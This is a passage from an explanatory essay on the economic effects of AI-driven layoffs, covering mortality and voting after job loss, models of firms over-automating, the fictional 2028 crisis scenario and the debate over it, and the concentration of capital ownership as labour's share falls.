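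It is hard to know how much of the pause in wage growth machines caused, because Britain was also at war with France for much of the period, its population was growing fast, and food was expensive. Historians also disagree about how much wages grew, and Gregory Clark's figures show more growth than the ones Allen uses.

### Deaths after layoffs

Losing a job also seems to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. In the year after a mass layoff, the men who lost their jobs died at a rate 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Twenty years later their death rate was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that continued for the rest of their lives, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

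The risk was small in absolute terms. About 4 in 1,000 of these men died each year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so a 50 to 100 per cent increase would mean 2 to 4 extra deaths per 1,000 men in the first year.

Job loss itself probably caused deaths, at least among men who had held secure jobs in a hard-hit state. Firms may lay off their least healthy workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. A manager's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, and they found long-run effects of about the same size.

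The reason for the increase in mortality is less certain. Men who lost more pay also had a larger increase in mortality, and Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could explain half to three-quarters of the long-run effect. But depression or illness could have both lowered a man's pay and led to his death. Losing employer health insurance may also have contributed, but they had no data on it.

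Studies elsewhere give mixed results. Sullivan and von Wachter cite Swedish work that found higher mortality among men for up to four years after a closure, and Finnish work that found no effect. Economic conditions at the time of the layoff also seem to matter. Noelke and Beckfield (2014), in *Recessions, job loss, and mortality among older US adults*, followed people who were in work between the ages of 45 and 66. Those who lost a job in a recession were 1.6 times as likely to die as those who kept theirs (uncertainty range 1.1 to 2.3). Job loss outside recessions was not linked to mortality.

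O'Brien (2023) describes a comparison of American counties where a car assembly plant closed with counties where the plant stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid overdoses killed 8.6 more people per 100,000, an increase of 85 per cent. The rise was largest among white men of working age. The closures happened while opioids were spreading across the country, so unemployment may have worsened an epidemic that it would not have started on its own.

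Automation has had similar effects. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, examined the spread of industrial robots in the United States from 1993 to 2007, using differences in automation that local conditions did not cause. Mortality rose among men and women aged 45 to 54 where more robots arrived. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the increase included deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease.

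Robots can also make work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* reports that areas with more robots had fewer injuries at work, by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers for each standard deviation of exposure. But these areas also had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol. Studies of areas can't show whether the people who died had lost their jobs. They might have been neighbours of those who had, or young people who never found a factory job.

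### Why fewer people can die in a depression

Death rates fell during the Great Depression, though one would expect them to have risen sharply if layoffs kill people. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, in *Life and death during the Great Depression*, found that for most age groups in the United States, mortality peaked in boom years such as 1926 and 1929 and declined from 1930 to 1933. Suicide was the exception. According to *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States*, the American suicide rate reached its historical peak of 21.9 per 100,000 in 1932, although it had been climbing since 1920.

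Suicides accounted for less than 2 per cent of deaths, so a increase of a quarter in suicides would raise total deaths by less than 0.5 per cent. A small fall in deaths from other causes would be enough to hide that increase.

Greece shows what some of those other causes might be. *Medium-term impact of the economic crisis on mortality* reports that Greek suicide rates rose by an average of 7.8 per cent a year after 2009, compared with 1.6 per cent before the crisis. Death rates from transport accidents had been falling by 2.7 per cent a year and then fell by 7 per cent a year. Overall mortality kept falling at roughly its old pace.

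Sullivan and von Wachter see no conflict between such findings and their own. In a recession, the average worker may have more time for sleep and exercise without losing much lifetime income, but a laid-off worker loses income for decades and, once back in work, has no more free time than before.

Suppose there are a million workers, of whom 4 in every 1,000 die each year, or 4,000 in total. In a recession, 50,000 of them lose their jobs, which doubles their risk of dying, so 400 of them die instead of 200. The risk for the other workers falls by 6 per cent, so 3,572 of them die instead of 3,800. Total deaths fall from 4,000 to 3,972, even though job loss caused 200 extra deaths.

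This works well for an ordinary recession but less well for the 1930s, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. If a quarter of workers had a 50 per cent higher risk of death, deaths among all workers would rise by about 12 per cent, which would be hard to miss. Losing a job therefore probably raised the risk of death less in the 1930s than in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. Many of the unemployed may have had less secure jobs to begin with, or felt less ashamed when so many neighbours were also out of work.

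The Depression probably did not improve health much either. American life expectancy had been rising since 1900, and it rose at roughly the same rate in 1930–33. This suggests that a rich country can have very high unemployment for several years without a visible increase in total deaths.

As the Soviet economy collapsed, male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Much of the rise in deaths came from heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence among men of working age. If mass unemployment from AI did the same to a rich country, most people would call it a catastrophe.

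But other changes affected Russians more than unemployment did. Many firms kept their workers and paid them late or not at all, so official unemployment stayed fairly low in the worst years. Inflation destroyed people's savings, and hospitals and the police deteriorated along with the rest of the state. Vodka became cheap and plentiful just after an anti-alcohol campaign ended, and some of the men who died in the early 1990s might have died a few years earlier without the campaign. Poland had higher unemployment than Russia in those years, yet its life expectancy was rising again by 1992.

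Russia's experience is therefore better evidence about state collapse than about job loss. It would be relevant to AI if economic disruption became so severe that governments could no longer pay for hospitals and pensions.

### Votes and riots

Economic shocks can also change how people vote. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' vote share rose by 30 per cent on average, equivalent to a rise from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. It did not find the same pattern after normal recessions, or after severe economic shocks without a financial crisis.

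That fits poorly with the idea that unemployment leads directly to extremism. One possible explanation is that voters may forgive a government for a bad harvest or a fall in exports, but not for rescuing banks whose managers caused the crisis. If so, the political reaction to AI would depend partly on whether people saw job losses as bad luck or as something that a few rich companies had done to them. However, financial crises don't strike countries at random, and comparing elections can't fully separate the effects of a crisis from those of the government's response.

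Most of the political effects fade. Cohen-Setton, writing for the think tank Bruegel, reports that far-right voting is back near its historical average ten years after a crisis. That is reassuring only if far-right parties stay out of power in the meantime. The Nazi Party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, and a year later it had banned every other party.

Austerity may have helped the Nazis win votes. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and three co-authors studied about a thousand German districts in the elections of 1930 to 1933, when the government was raising taxes and cutting spending during the slump. Districts that suffered more from this austerity gave the Nazis a larger share of the vote. The result held when the researchers compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which makes it less likely that some other local difference explains it.

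District figures don't show how individuals voted, but the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues estimated the votes of different social groups. Unemployed people seem to have leaned more towards the Communists than the Nazis. The Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were poor or getting poorer but at little risk of unemployment, so a count of lost jobs would have missed many of the voters who mattered most.

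The China shock shows that job losses can change how people vote even without a financial crisis. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that the parts of the United States more exposed to Chinese competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. White-majority areas moved towards conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities were the majority moved towards liberal Democrats. In western Europe, regions that faced more Chinese competition gave more votes to nationalist parties. Unlike the losses in a normal recession, these were concentrated in particular places and lasted for many years, which may be why their effects differ from those that Funke and his colleagues measured.

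The clearest link between machines and unrest comes from 1830, when farm workers across southern and eastern England burned barns and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Threshing by hand had given them work through the winter. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used old newspaper advertisements to find which parishes had the machines, and riots were much more common there. Farmers mostly wanted the machines where the soil suited wheat, so the researchers could also use soil quality to check that the machines led to the riots, rather than something else about those parishes. The state put down the riots, which did not come close to toppling the government.

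### Educated workers in many countries at once

Most of the people in these studies worked in factories or on farms, and the China shock did the most harm to workers without a college education. AI may affect office workers first. Those with degrees might be hurt less, since educated people usually have more savings and are more willing to move for work.

Degrees have done little to protect workers from technology that replaces their tasks. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations, and followed individual American workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016. After inventors developed technology that could do a job's routine tasks, people in that job earned less, whether or not they had a degree. People who lost their jobs accounted for more than half of the average fall in earnings.

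Kogan and colleagues found that even technology that helped workers do their jobs slightly lowered the earnings of people already in the occupation, especially those who were older or better paid, though it raised employment and newcomers' pay. Other workers in the same industry gained, provided the technology did not affect their own tasks. Those gains would be smaller if AI could do nearly everyone's tasks.

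A shock in many countries at once would remove some of the ways people have recovered before. One is moving, though so few American factory workers moved that losing this option may matter less than expected. Higher unemployment would probably make each layoff more costly, as it did for the men Davis and von Wachter studied. But their study covers only the range of unemployment seen in postwar American recessions, and nobody knows whether the cost would keep rising if unemployment reached 20 or 30 per cent.

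The studies with the most convincing designs are the least useful for judging the damage AI could do, because they compare people affected by job losses with people who were not. If AI affected nearly everyone, there would be few unaffected people to compare, and the effects shared by both groups, which these studies leave out, would matter most. Some of those effects are good, such as cheaper goods and services, but others could be very bad.

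Autor and colleagues suggest that towns which lost factories recovered partly because retired workers received Social Security and Medicare (federal pensions and health insurance), which paid for new jobs in hospitals and clinics. Much of that money came from taxes on workers in places that Chinese imports had barely touched. If AI cut office workers' pay across the whole country, the government would have to fund the same support while its payroll tax revenue was falling.

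## How layoffs could shrink demand and unsettle credit

People who lose a salary spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to businesses other than the one that laid them off. Economists call this a demand externality. If it is large enough, firms that automate to raise their profits could leave all firms with lower profits than if they had held back. Weaker sales and lost salaries also make debts harder to repay, so layoffs could in principle lead to a financial crisis.

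### Why firms might automate too much

Falk and Tsoukalas work through the demand problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). In their model, N identical firms compete in one sector. Each has L tasks and chooses what share of them, α, to automate. The outcome depends on a few quantities:

- *w* is the wage for a task and *c* is the cost of having AI do it, so the firm saves *s* = *w* − *c*.
- λ is the share of workers' income that they spend on the sector's own products.
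- η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace, through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* is therefore the amount of sales the sector loses when a firm automates one task.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI to the next one is *k*α.

Suppose each task is a whole job, each firm has 100 of them, and *w* = 1 stands for a salary of $100,000. Let *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1. AI does a job for $30,000, which saves the firm $70,000. The displaced worker finds $30,000 of other income, and so is $70,000 poorer. The worker would have spent half of that on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35,000 of sales.

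If five firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the job loses only $7,000 of those sales, and its four rivals lose the other $28,000. Automating the job is worth $63,000 to the firm before the cost of fitting AI to the job. That cost is about $1,000 for the first job, $35,000 for the 35th and $63,000 for the 63rd, so the firm automates 63 jobs. If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole $35,000 loss, and each would stop at 35 jobs.

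In general, a firm's profit is L(*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2) plus a part that automation doesn't affect, where α is the share of tasks the firm automates and ᾱ is the average share across all firms. When one of N firms raises its own α, the average rises by only 1/N as much. Its profit therefore peaks where *s* − ℓ/N − *k*α = 0, which gives a competitive rate of (*s* − ℓ/N)/*k*. When all firms raise α together, the average rises by the same amount, so total profit peaks at a cooperative rate of (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

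The difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/*k*. It grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it automates at the cooperative rate.

| Number of firms | Share automated | Each firm's gain over no automation | Workers' income compared with before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | $612,500 | 76% |
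| Two | 53% | $459,000 | 63% |
| Five | 63% | $220,500 | 56% |
| Twenty | 68% | $60,000 | 52% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

With very many firms, owners replace 70 per cent of their workers and gain nothing, because the lost sales in this example are exactly half the saving. If the lost sales were more than half the saving, owners would be worse off than with no automation, and if they were less than half, owners would keep some of the gain.

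Knowing this doesn't help a firm that has to act alone. If its four rivals each automate 63 jobs, a firm that stops at 35 makes $392,000 less than if it had matched them. Their layoffs hurt it either way, so its best choice is the same whatever they do. A promise among the firms to hold back would therefore fail unless something enforced it.

Owners do worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI can do the $100,000 job for $80,000 and costs nothing to integrate. Each automated job saves $20,000 but removes $35,000 of sales from the sector. With five firms, a firm that automates a job loses only $7,000 of those sales, so every firm automates every job. Each ends up $15,000 poorer for every job it cut.

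### Which assumptions the result needs

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the gap narrows but doesn't close. If owners spent half their profits there, five firms would automate 58 jobs each instead of 63. With very many firms, the figure would stay near 70, because each firm would get back only a tiny part of what its own owners spent.

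Wages are also fixed at first. If layoffs instead push the salary down to $60,000, then for each job automated, a firm saves $30,000 and the sector loses $21,000 of sales. Five firms would each automate about 26 jobs, compared with a cooperative rate of 9, taking that salary as given. The gap shrinks from 28 jobs to 17. It disappears only as the salary approaches the $30,000 that AI costs, and by then the people still employed are badly paid too.

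The result is much more sensitive to what happens to displaced workers. If their new jobs pay as well as their old ones, there is no gap, and if the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think most economies are far from either case, and cite the lasting losses of laid-off workers in Pennsylvania. But those workers lost about 25 per cent of their earnings, and the example assumes a loss of 70 per cent. With a 25 per cent loss, the automation rate is 67.5 per cent with five firms and 57.5 per cent if they cooperate, so most of the automation would happen even with cooperation.

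Falk and Tsoukalas also let new firms enter the market in their model, which doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse by increasing the number of firms. More productive AI also widens the gap. A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did can take customers from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate, but no firm gains customers when they all do this.

A weakness in the argument is that its measure of loss leaves out what buyers save. In the basic model, the firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and the price falls until buyers take all of it. With five firms, each loses about $2.2 million of sales, so its customers pay about $2.2 million less for the same goods. Falk and Tsoukalas call over-automation a deadweight loss, one that harms workers and owners without benefiting anyone else, but they count only those two groups' incomes, measured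 in money. They concede a version of this point for more productive AI, where they say their measure understates the gain to consumers.

They keep the assumption of a single sector, arguing that more sectors would make things worse because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. But other sectors also receive money that the model leaves out. Owners may spend what they save on wages on holidays or new buildings, and the AI company pays for engineers and electricity. One sector can therefore lose sales without total spending in the economy falling.

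The model also has no central bank or government that responds to a slump. It therefore supports the claim that competing firms may automate too fast for their own good more strongly than the claim that AI will cause a recession. Falk and Tsoukalas say they have found a weakness in the economy but have not diagnosed a current crisis. They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits.

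### When the money leaves town

The argument is stronger for a region that buys its AI from elsewhere. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region whose service firms all use AI already and must decide whether to also keep a full team of specialists. Wages mostly stay in the region, while AI fees go to a supplier outside it. The region shares its currency and interest rate with the rest of the country, so no central bank will cut rates just to help it.

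Suppose a design studio with a full team pays $400,000 in wages and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. With a smaller team it pays $100,000 in wages but keeps only 70 cents, because AI fees take more of each dollar when fewer people improve the work. The full team is more profitable if sales exceed $1.5 million. If every firm in town keeps its full team, each sells $1.6 million. If they all automate, workers at each firm lose $300,000 in pay and spend $200,000 less locally, so each firm's sales fall to $1.4 million.

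Each firm makes $1.04 million when all keep their teams and $880,000 when all automate. A firm that automated while the others kept their teams would make $1.02 million, and one that rebuilt its team alone in the slump would make $860,000. In both cases the firm would make $20,000 less by switching, so the town can stay in either state.

In this model, unlike Falk and Tsoukalas's, firms would keep their teams if they expected other firms to do the same. Banerjee and Wang find that expectations can decide the outcome. From the same starting point, firms rebuild if they expect sales to grow and automate if they expect sales to shrink. Flexible wages make the trap less likely but don't rule it out. Local ownership can make it more likely, since AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms.

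A country that imports most of its AI could have a similar problem, though it could cut interest rates if it has its own currency. A country that is home to the AI companies would keep much of the money.

### A fictional crisis in 2028

Neither model includes banks or debts. The best-known account of how the damage from AI layoffs could spread to them is fiction, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It was published on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated 30 June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini and Shah wrote it to explore a risk they thought investors had neglected.

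In the story, companies begin replacing office workers in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and the companies spend much of what they save on more AI. One firm that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Because this lowers its total costs by $15 million, weak sales don't slow the purchase of AI. Software companies suffer early because they charge for each user, so customers that cut 15 per cent of their staff also cancel 15 per cent of their licences.

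Layoffs reduce spending after a delay, but the drop is large. Well-paid people who lose their jobs live on savings for a few months before they cut back, and people who still have jobs save more in case they are next. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and thousands of others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. The memo estimates that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent.

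The trouble then reaches private credit, loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. Funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

These funds have no depositors who can demand their money back, so they ought to be able to wait. But some of the money belongs to life insurers that the fund managers own, and those insurers have promised retirement incomes to ordinary households. Regulators become nervous and require the insurers to hold more capital against the loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. A crash follows in November 2027.

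In the scenario, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and American shares have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. In San Francisco, house prices have fallen 11 per cent in a year and more people are missing mortgage payments. The narrator fears for the country's $13 trillion of home loans but says that a full mortgage crisis has not yet begun.

These figures would fit a very bad recession. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009, and shares lost more than half their value between 2007 and 2009. The fictional crisis would be worse because its cause continues. After a housing glut, builders eventually stop and the surplus sells, but in the scenario AI keeps improving during the slump. Citrini Research describes this as a loop with "no natural brake".

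In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, automation stops once the next job costs more to automate than it saves, and the fall in sales doesn't cause further layoffs. Banerjee and Wang allow a downward spiral, but it ends at a lower level of employment. For the spiral to continue indefinitely, AI would have to keep making more jobs worth cutting faster than displaced workers found other work.

### The reaction on Wall Street

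Shares fell on the Monday after publication. Comments on a LessWrong forum post, also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, put the day's falls at 1 per cent for the S&P 500, 6.6 per cent for DoorDash, 5.8 per cent for Mastercard and 7.2 per cent for American Express. All three companies do badly in the story. In the financial newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas also reports falls of 9 per cent for KKR, a private credit manager, and 821 points for the Dow Jones index.

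Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". It is hard to say how much the fiction contributed. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out that investors were already uneasy about new tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The fall in share prices is also weak evidence that the scenario was right, because it shows only that some investors had become more worried.

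### Who would buy the extra output

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), objecting that the story broke the rules of national accounting. The memo had described "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates among people. But everything an economy produces and sells has a buyer, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

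That is a good objection to the phrase but a weaker one to the story. The accounts have to balance, but they can balance at a low level of output. If AI makes an economy able to produce $110 of goods and people want to buy only $95, firms will cut production to $95, perhaps after letting unsold stock pile up for a while. In the memo, output grows while companies invest heavily in AI and then shrinks in 2027, which is consistent with the accounts balancing.

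So we can't tell from the accounts whether enough people would want to buy. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of income and spend 95 per cent of it, while owners earn $40 and spend half. Together they consume $77, and the other $23 goes into investment. If AI moves $10 of income from workers to owners, consumption falls by $4.50 to $72.50. That is much less than the $10 workers lost, because owners spend some of what they gain. Production will still fall unless other spending makes up the $4.50.

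Lower prices would offset some of the lost demand. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman argues that if AI makes some goods cheaper, people whose jobs are safe will spend what they save on other things. He gives the example of video rental shops, which streaming wiped out within a few years. Workers and investors get hurt when an industry collapses, but he could not think of a case in which technology had caused an economic crisis by disrupting an industry. The 1990s boom led to a recession only when it ended.

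But video rental was a small industry, and few of its customers depended on it for their income. The argument would be weaker if AI threatened the incomes of office workers in general, since people who fear for their jobs may save rather than spend what they gain from lower prices.

Investment could fill more of the gap. Citadel Securities put American investment in AI at $650 billion a year, or 2 per cent of national income. Consumption is about 70 per cent of national income, so a 3 per cent fall in consumption would remove roughly as much spending as AI investment provides. AI investment would have to double to make up for it, and companies would invest that much only if they expected to sell the results.

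Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting slump would need much faster adoption of AI, nearly total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment, and no limit on the supply of computing power. These conditions seem stricter than necessary, because a serious recession doesn't require nearly everyone to lose their jobs. Unemployment in the fictional recession is 10 per cent.

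Limited computing power would slow layoffs, since heavy demand for AI would raise its price and make some workers worth keeping. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so the limit may not slow layoffs for long. Citadel Securities also showed that daily use of AI at work was steady and that advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent from a year earlier. These figures are evidence against the idea that a crisis had begun by February 2026, but they are little help in predicting 2028.

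Other commentators were divided. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong among the scenario's critics. Armstrong conceded that part of it might hold if wages lagged behind output for decades, as they did in early industrial Britain.

Automation could leave most households consuming less even if everything produced is sold. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses a model in which prices adjust until all markets clear, so a shortage of demand can't arise. Household consumption still falls in one scenario, where automation makes old equipment obsolete, pushes people into less skilled work, and sends most of its profits to owners outside the country's households. Consumption rises when productivity gains are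 larger and ownership is wider. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, but the placement relies on rough indicators, and he chose the bad scenario as a stress test.

### Whether debt could turn a slump into a crisis

Krugman makes one exception to his argument. He says AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lost from it were heavily in debt, because they would have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He says there is no evidence of this. But the second half of the fictional memo is about heavy debts, so the two sides disagree mainly over how much the losers owe and to whom.

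Falling prices and wages can make debts harder to repay. A household that earns $80,000 a year and pays $24,000 of it on loans has $56,000 left. If all prices and wages fell by 20 per cent, it would earn $64,000, still owe $24,000 and have $40,000 left. That would buy what $50,000 did before, so the household could buy about 11 per cent less even though its wages had kept pace with prices. Its lenders would gain as much as it lost, but they would probably spend less of that money than the household would have. The harm comes from the fall in pay, since the household would be better off if only prices fell.

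The memo's own figures on mortgages are fairly reassuring. Its borrowers put down 20 per cent on their homes. Someone who bought a $500,000 house that way owes at most $400,000, and after an 11 per cent fall in prices the house is worth $445,000. An owner who loses a job can sell, repay the loan and keep some money. Lenders would start to lose heavily only if prices fell by more than about 20 per cent. That could happen if many owners in the same cities had to sell at once, but prices in the story haven't fallen that far when the memo ends.

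The insurers look more vulnerable, because small losses on their assets can use up much of their capital. Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets, owes its customers $92 and has $8 of its own capital. If a tenth of its assets are software loans and all of them fall to 58 cents on the dollar, it loses $4.20, more than half of its capital. Few lenders' loans would all do as badly as the worst one in the memo. But a regulator or a customer might not know which insurers held the bad loans, especially if some had passed them to affiliates in Bermuda, as they do in the memo.

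High earners could also cut their spending before many of them lost their jobs. MUFG's *US Macro2Markets Outlook* (2026) attributes much of American growth to well-off people who spend more because their assets have risen in value. A sharp fall in share prices would remove that support. KPMG's *June 2026 Economic Compass* (2026) also credits the highest-income households with holding up spending, although it expects unemployment to stay in the low 4 per cent range through 2027.

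### What central banks and governments could do

Governments know how to treat a shortage of demand. A central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and reduces payments on some existing loans. It can also buy assets that nobody else wants and lend to sound institutions that are short of cash. Governments can cut taxes or send people money. If AI is pushing prices down, both can do a good deal of this without much risk of inflation.

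Some commenters on *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* therefore thought its scenario failed, since the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could create enough money to end the slump. Others replied that the authorities might not act in time, even if they were able to. The American tax authority has payment details for much of the population and sent out money during the pandemic, so the obstacle to doing so again would be political. One commenter added that even if a good response were 95 per cent likely, investors should care about the 5 per cent chance of a bad one.

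Citadel Securities expected data centre construction to raise inflation in the near term. If the first large layoffs came at the same time, a central bank might hesitate to cut interest rates. Once rates are close to zero, it can't cut them much further, and supporting demand depends more on government spending and taxes.

A prompt policy response would probably prevent the worst of the fictional crisis, but it might not bring back the jobs. In an ordinary recession, people spend more when interest rates fall or the government sends them cheques, and firms hire workers to meet the new demand. If AI could meet that demand more cheaply, firms would buy more computing power instead. Total spending would recover, but people like the former product manager who now drives for Uber would not get their old jobs back.

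## Who receives the income when labour's share falls

The part of an economy's income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, land and other scarce inputs. If workers' share of each $100 falls from $60 to $40, owners receive $60 instead of $40. Whether most people end up poorer depends on how many of them are also owners.

Owners have to use part of their income to replace machines that wear out or go out of date. Suppose replacements originally took $10 of their $40, but take $25 of their $60 once much of their capital is computer chips. Owners then have $35 left instead of $30. Workers have lost $20, but owners have gained only $5, because the other $15 goes towards replacing chips. Owners can therefore gain less than the fall in labour's share implies.

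### Who the owners are

Wages differ a lot between households, wealth differs more, and shareholdings differ most. The wealth figures in the table below are from the Federal Reserve, as reported by Beren (2026) in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The shareholding figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel.

| American households | Share of all wealth, mid-2026 | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
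|---|---:|---:|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | 1% |

If companies cut their wage bills by $100 and paid the money out as dividends, the poorer half of households would get about $1 of it.

That half owns about $4 trillion in total, according to *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026). This is roughly $60,000 per household, which would earn $3,000 a year at a 5 per cent return. About half of the $4 trillion is property, mostly the homes people live in. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is an especially poor way to share in the gains from automation, since nobody needs it to make robots or run a data centre. But owning a home does protect people from rising rents.

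The recent trend is less one-sided than the totals suggest. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the richest 0.1 per cent have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the rest of the top 1 per cent gained 68 per cent. Yet Ensign and Lahart found that the poorer half's wealth grew faster in percentage terms than any other group's, because of house prices and pandemic relief. The poorer half started with so little that the gap in dollars still widened greatly.

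### How fortunes compound

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $100,000, and both earn 10 per cent a year. The first saves 80 per cent of its return and the second 20 per cent. After 30 years they have about $10.1 million and $181,000, so the first family is 56 times as rich as the second, up from 10 times. If the first family earns 12 per cent instead, because it can afford better investments, it ends up 86 times as rich.

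Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, and Trammell and Patel agree. When the rich accumulate capital, each new machine earns less, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Workers become more valuable, so wages rise and the process corrects itself. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

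They expect this correction to fail once robots and AI no longer need workers to be useful. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest inequality would settle at an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save at a higher rate or earn higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

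Small investors may also find it harder to buy the best assets. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, and ownership of these firms is mostly limited to founders, early employees and large investors. Some eventually sell shares to the public, as SpaceX did in June 2026 in the largest flotation in history, but anyone who bought SpaceX shares at the early peak soon lost a lot of money.

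People usually acquire capital by saving from their wages, and Trammell and Patel point out that they could no longer do this if wages became negligible. A young person's wealth would then depend almost entirely on inheritance. In the past, the children of a foolish heir who spent the family fortune could work their way back up, which would not be possible under full automation.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to one of 100 per cent. Capital's share can approach 100 per cent only if labour becomes worthless or capital grows without limit, and the second requires investors to earn an acceptable return however many machines already exist. Scarce land or energy could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because it makes existing machines lose value faster. If investors want 5 per cent a year and a $100,000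 machine loses 10 per cent of its value annually, it has to earn $15,000 a year. AI chips lose about 30 per cent, so $100,000 of chips has to earn $35,000. Investors would stop adding machines much sooner, perhaps when capital's share had reached 60 or 70 per cent.

This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the forecast, but a much weaker argument that ownership would stay broad. If shareholdings looked like those in the table, a capital share of 70 per cent would still make most people much poorer relative to owners.

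Other critics doubt that today's property rights would last. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI can do everything and that property law will stay stable. One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AI systems will eventually own the capital themselves, because they will understand new kinds of asset before people do. If either is right, even people who own shares may not be protected.

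### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers' savings also help pay for automation, because banks and pension funds invest them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without this money. They call this "automation breakaway", the point at which savings from machine and AI income are enough to maintain existing systems and pay for further automation.

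Suppose an economy produces $100 and needs $20 of investment to keep automating. Workers earn $60 and save a tenth of it, while owners earn $40 and save 35 per cent. Workers provide $6 and owners $14, so automation would slow down without the workers' savings. Now suppose further automation cuts wages to $35 and raises owners' income to $60. Owners then save $21, which covers the $20 without any savings from workers.

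In this example, breakaway happens even though total output falls to $95. Edhan and Hellman show that this is possible because owners save more, and the shift of income towards them can outweigh the loss of output. Automation that cuts wages too quickly may run short of funds before breakaway, but that limit no longer applies afterwards.

The model gives no date for any of this. Breakaway also need not mean that a few people own everything. Edhan and Hellman classify savings by the kind of income they come from, so a dividend that a worker reinvests counts as saving out of capital income. If every household held a large block of shares, the economy could stop needing savings from wages while ownership remained broad.

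### Trillion-dollar fortunes

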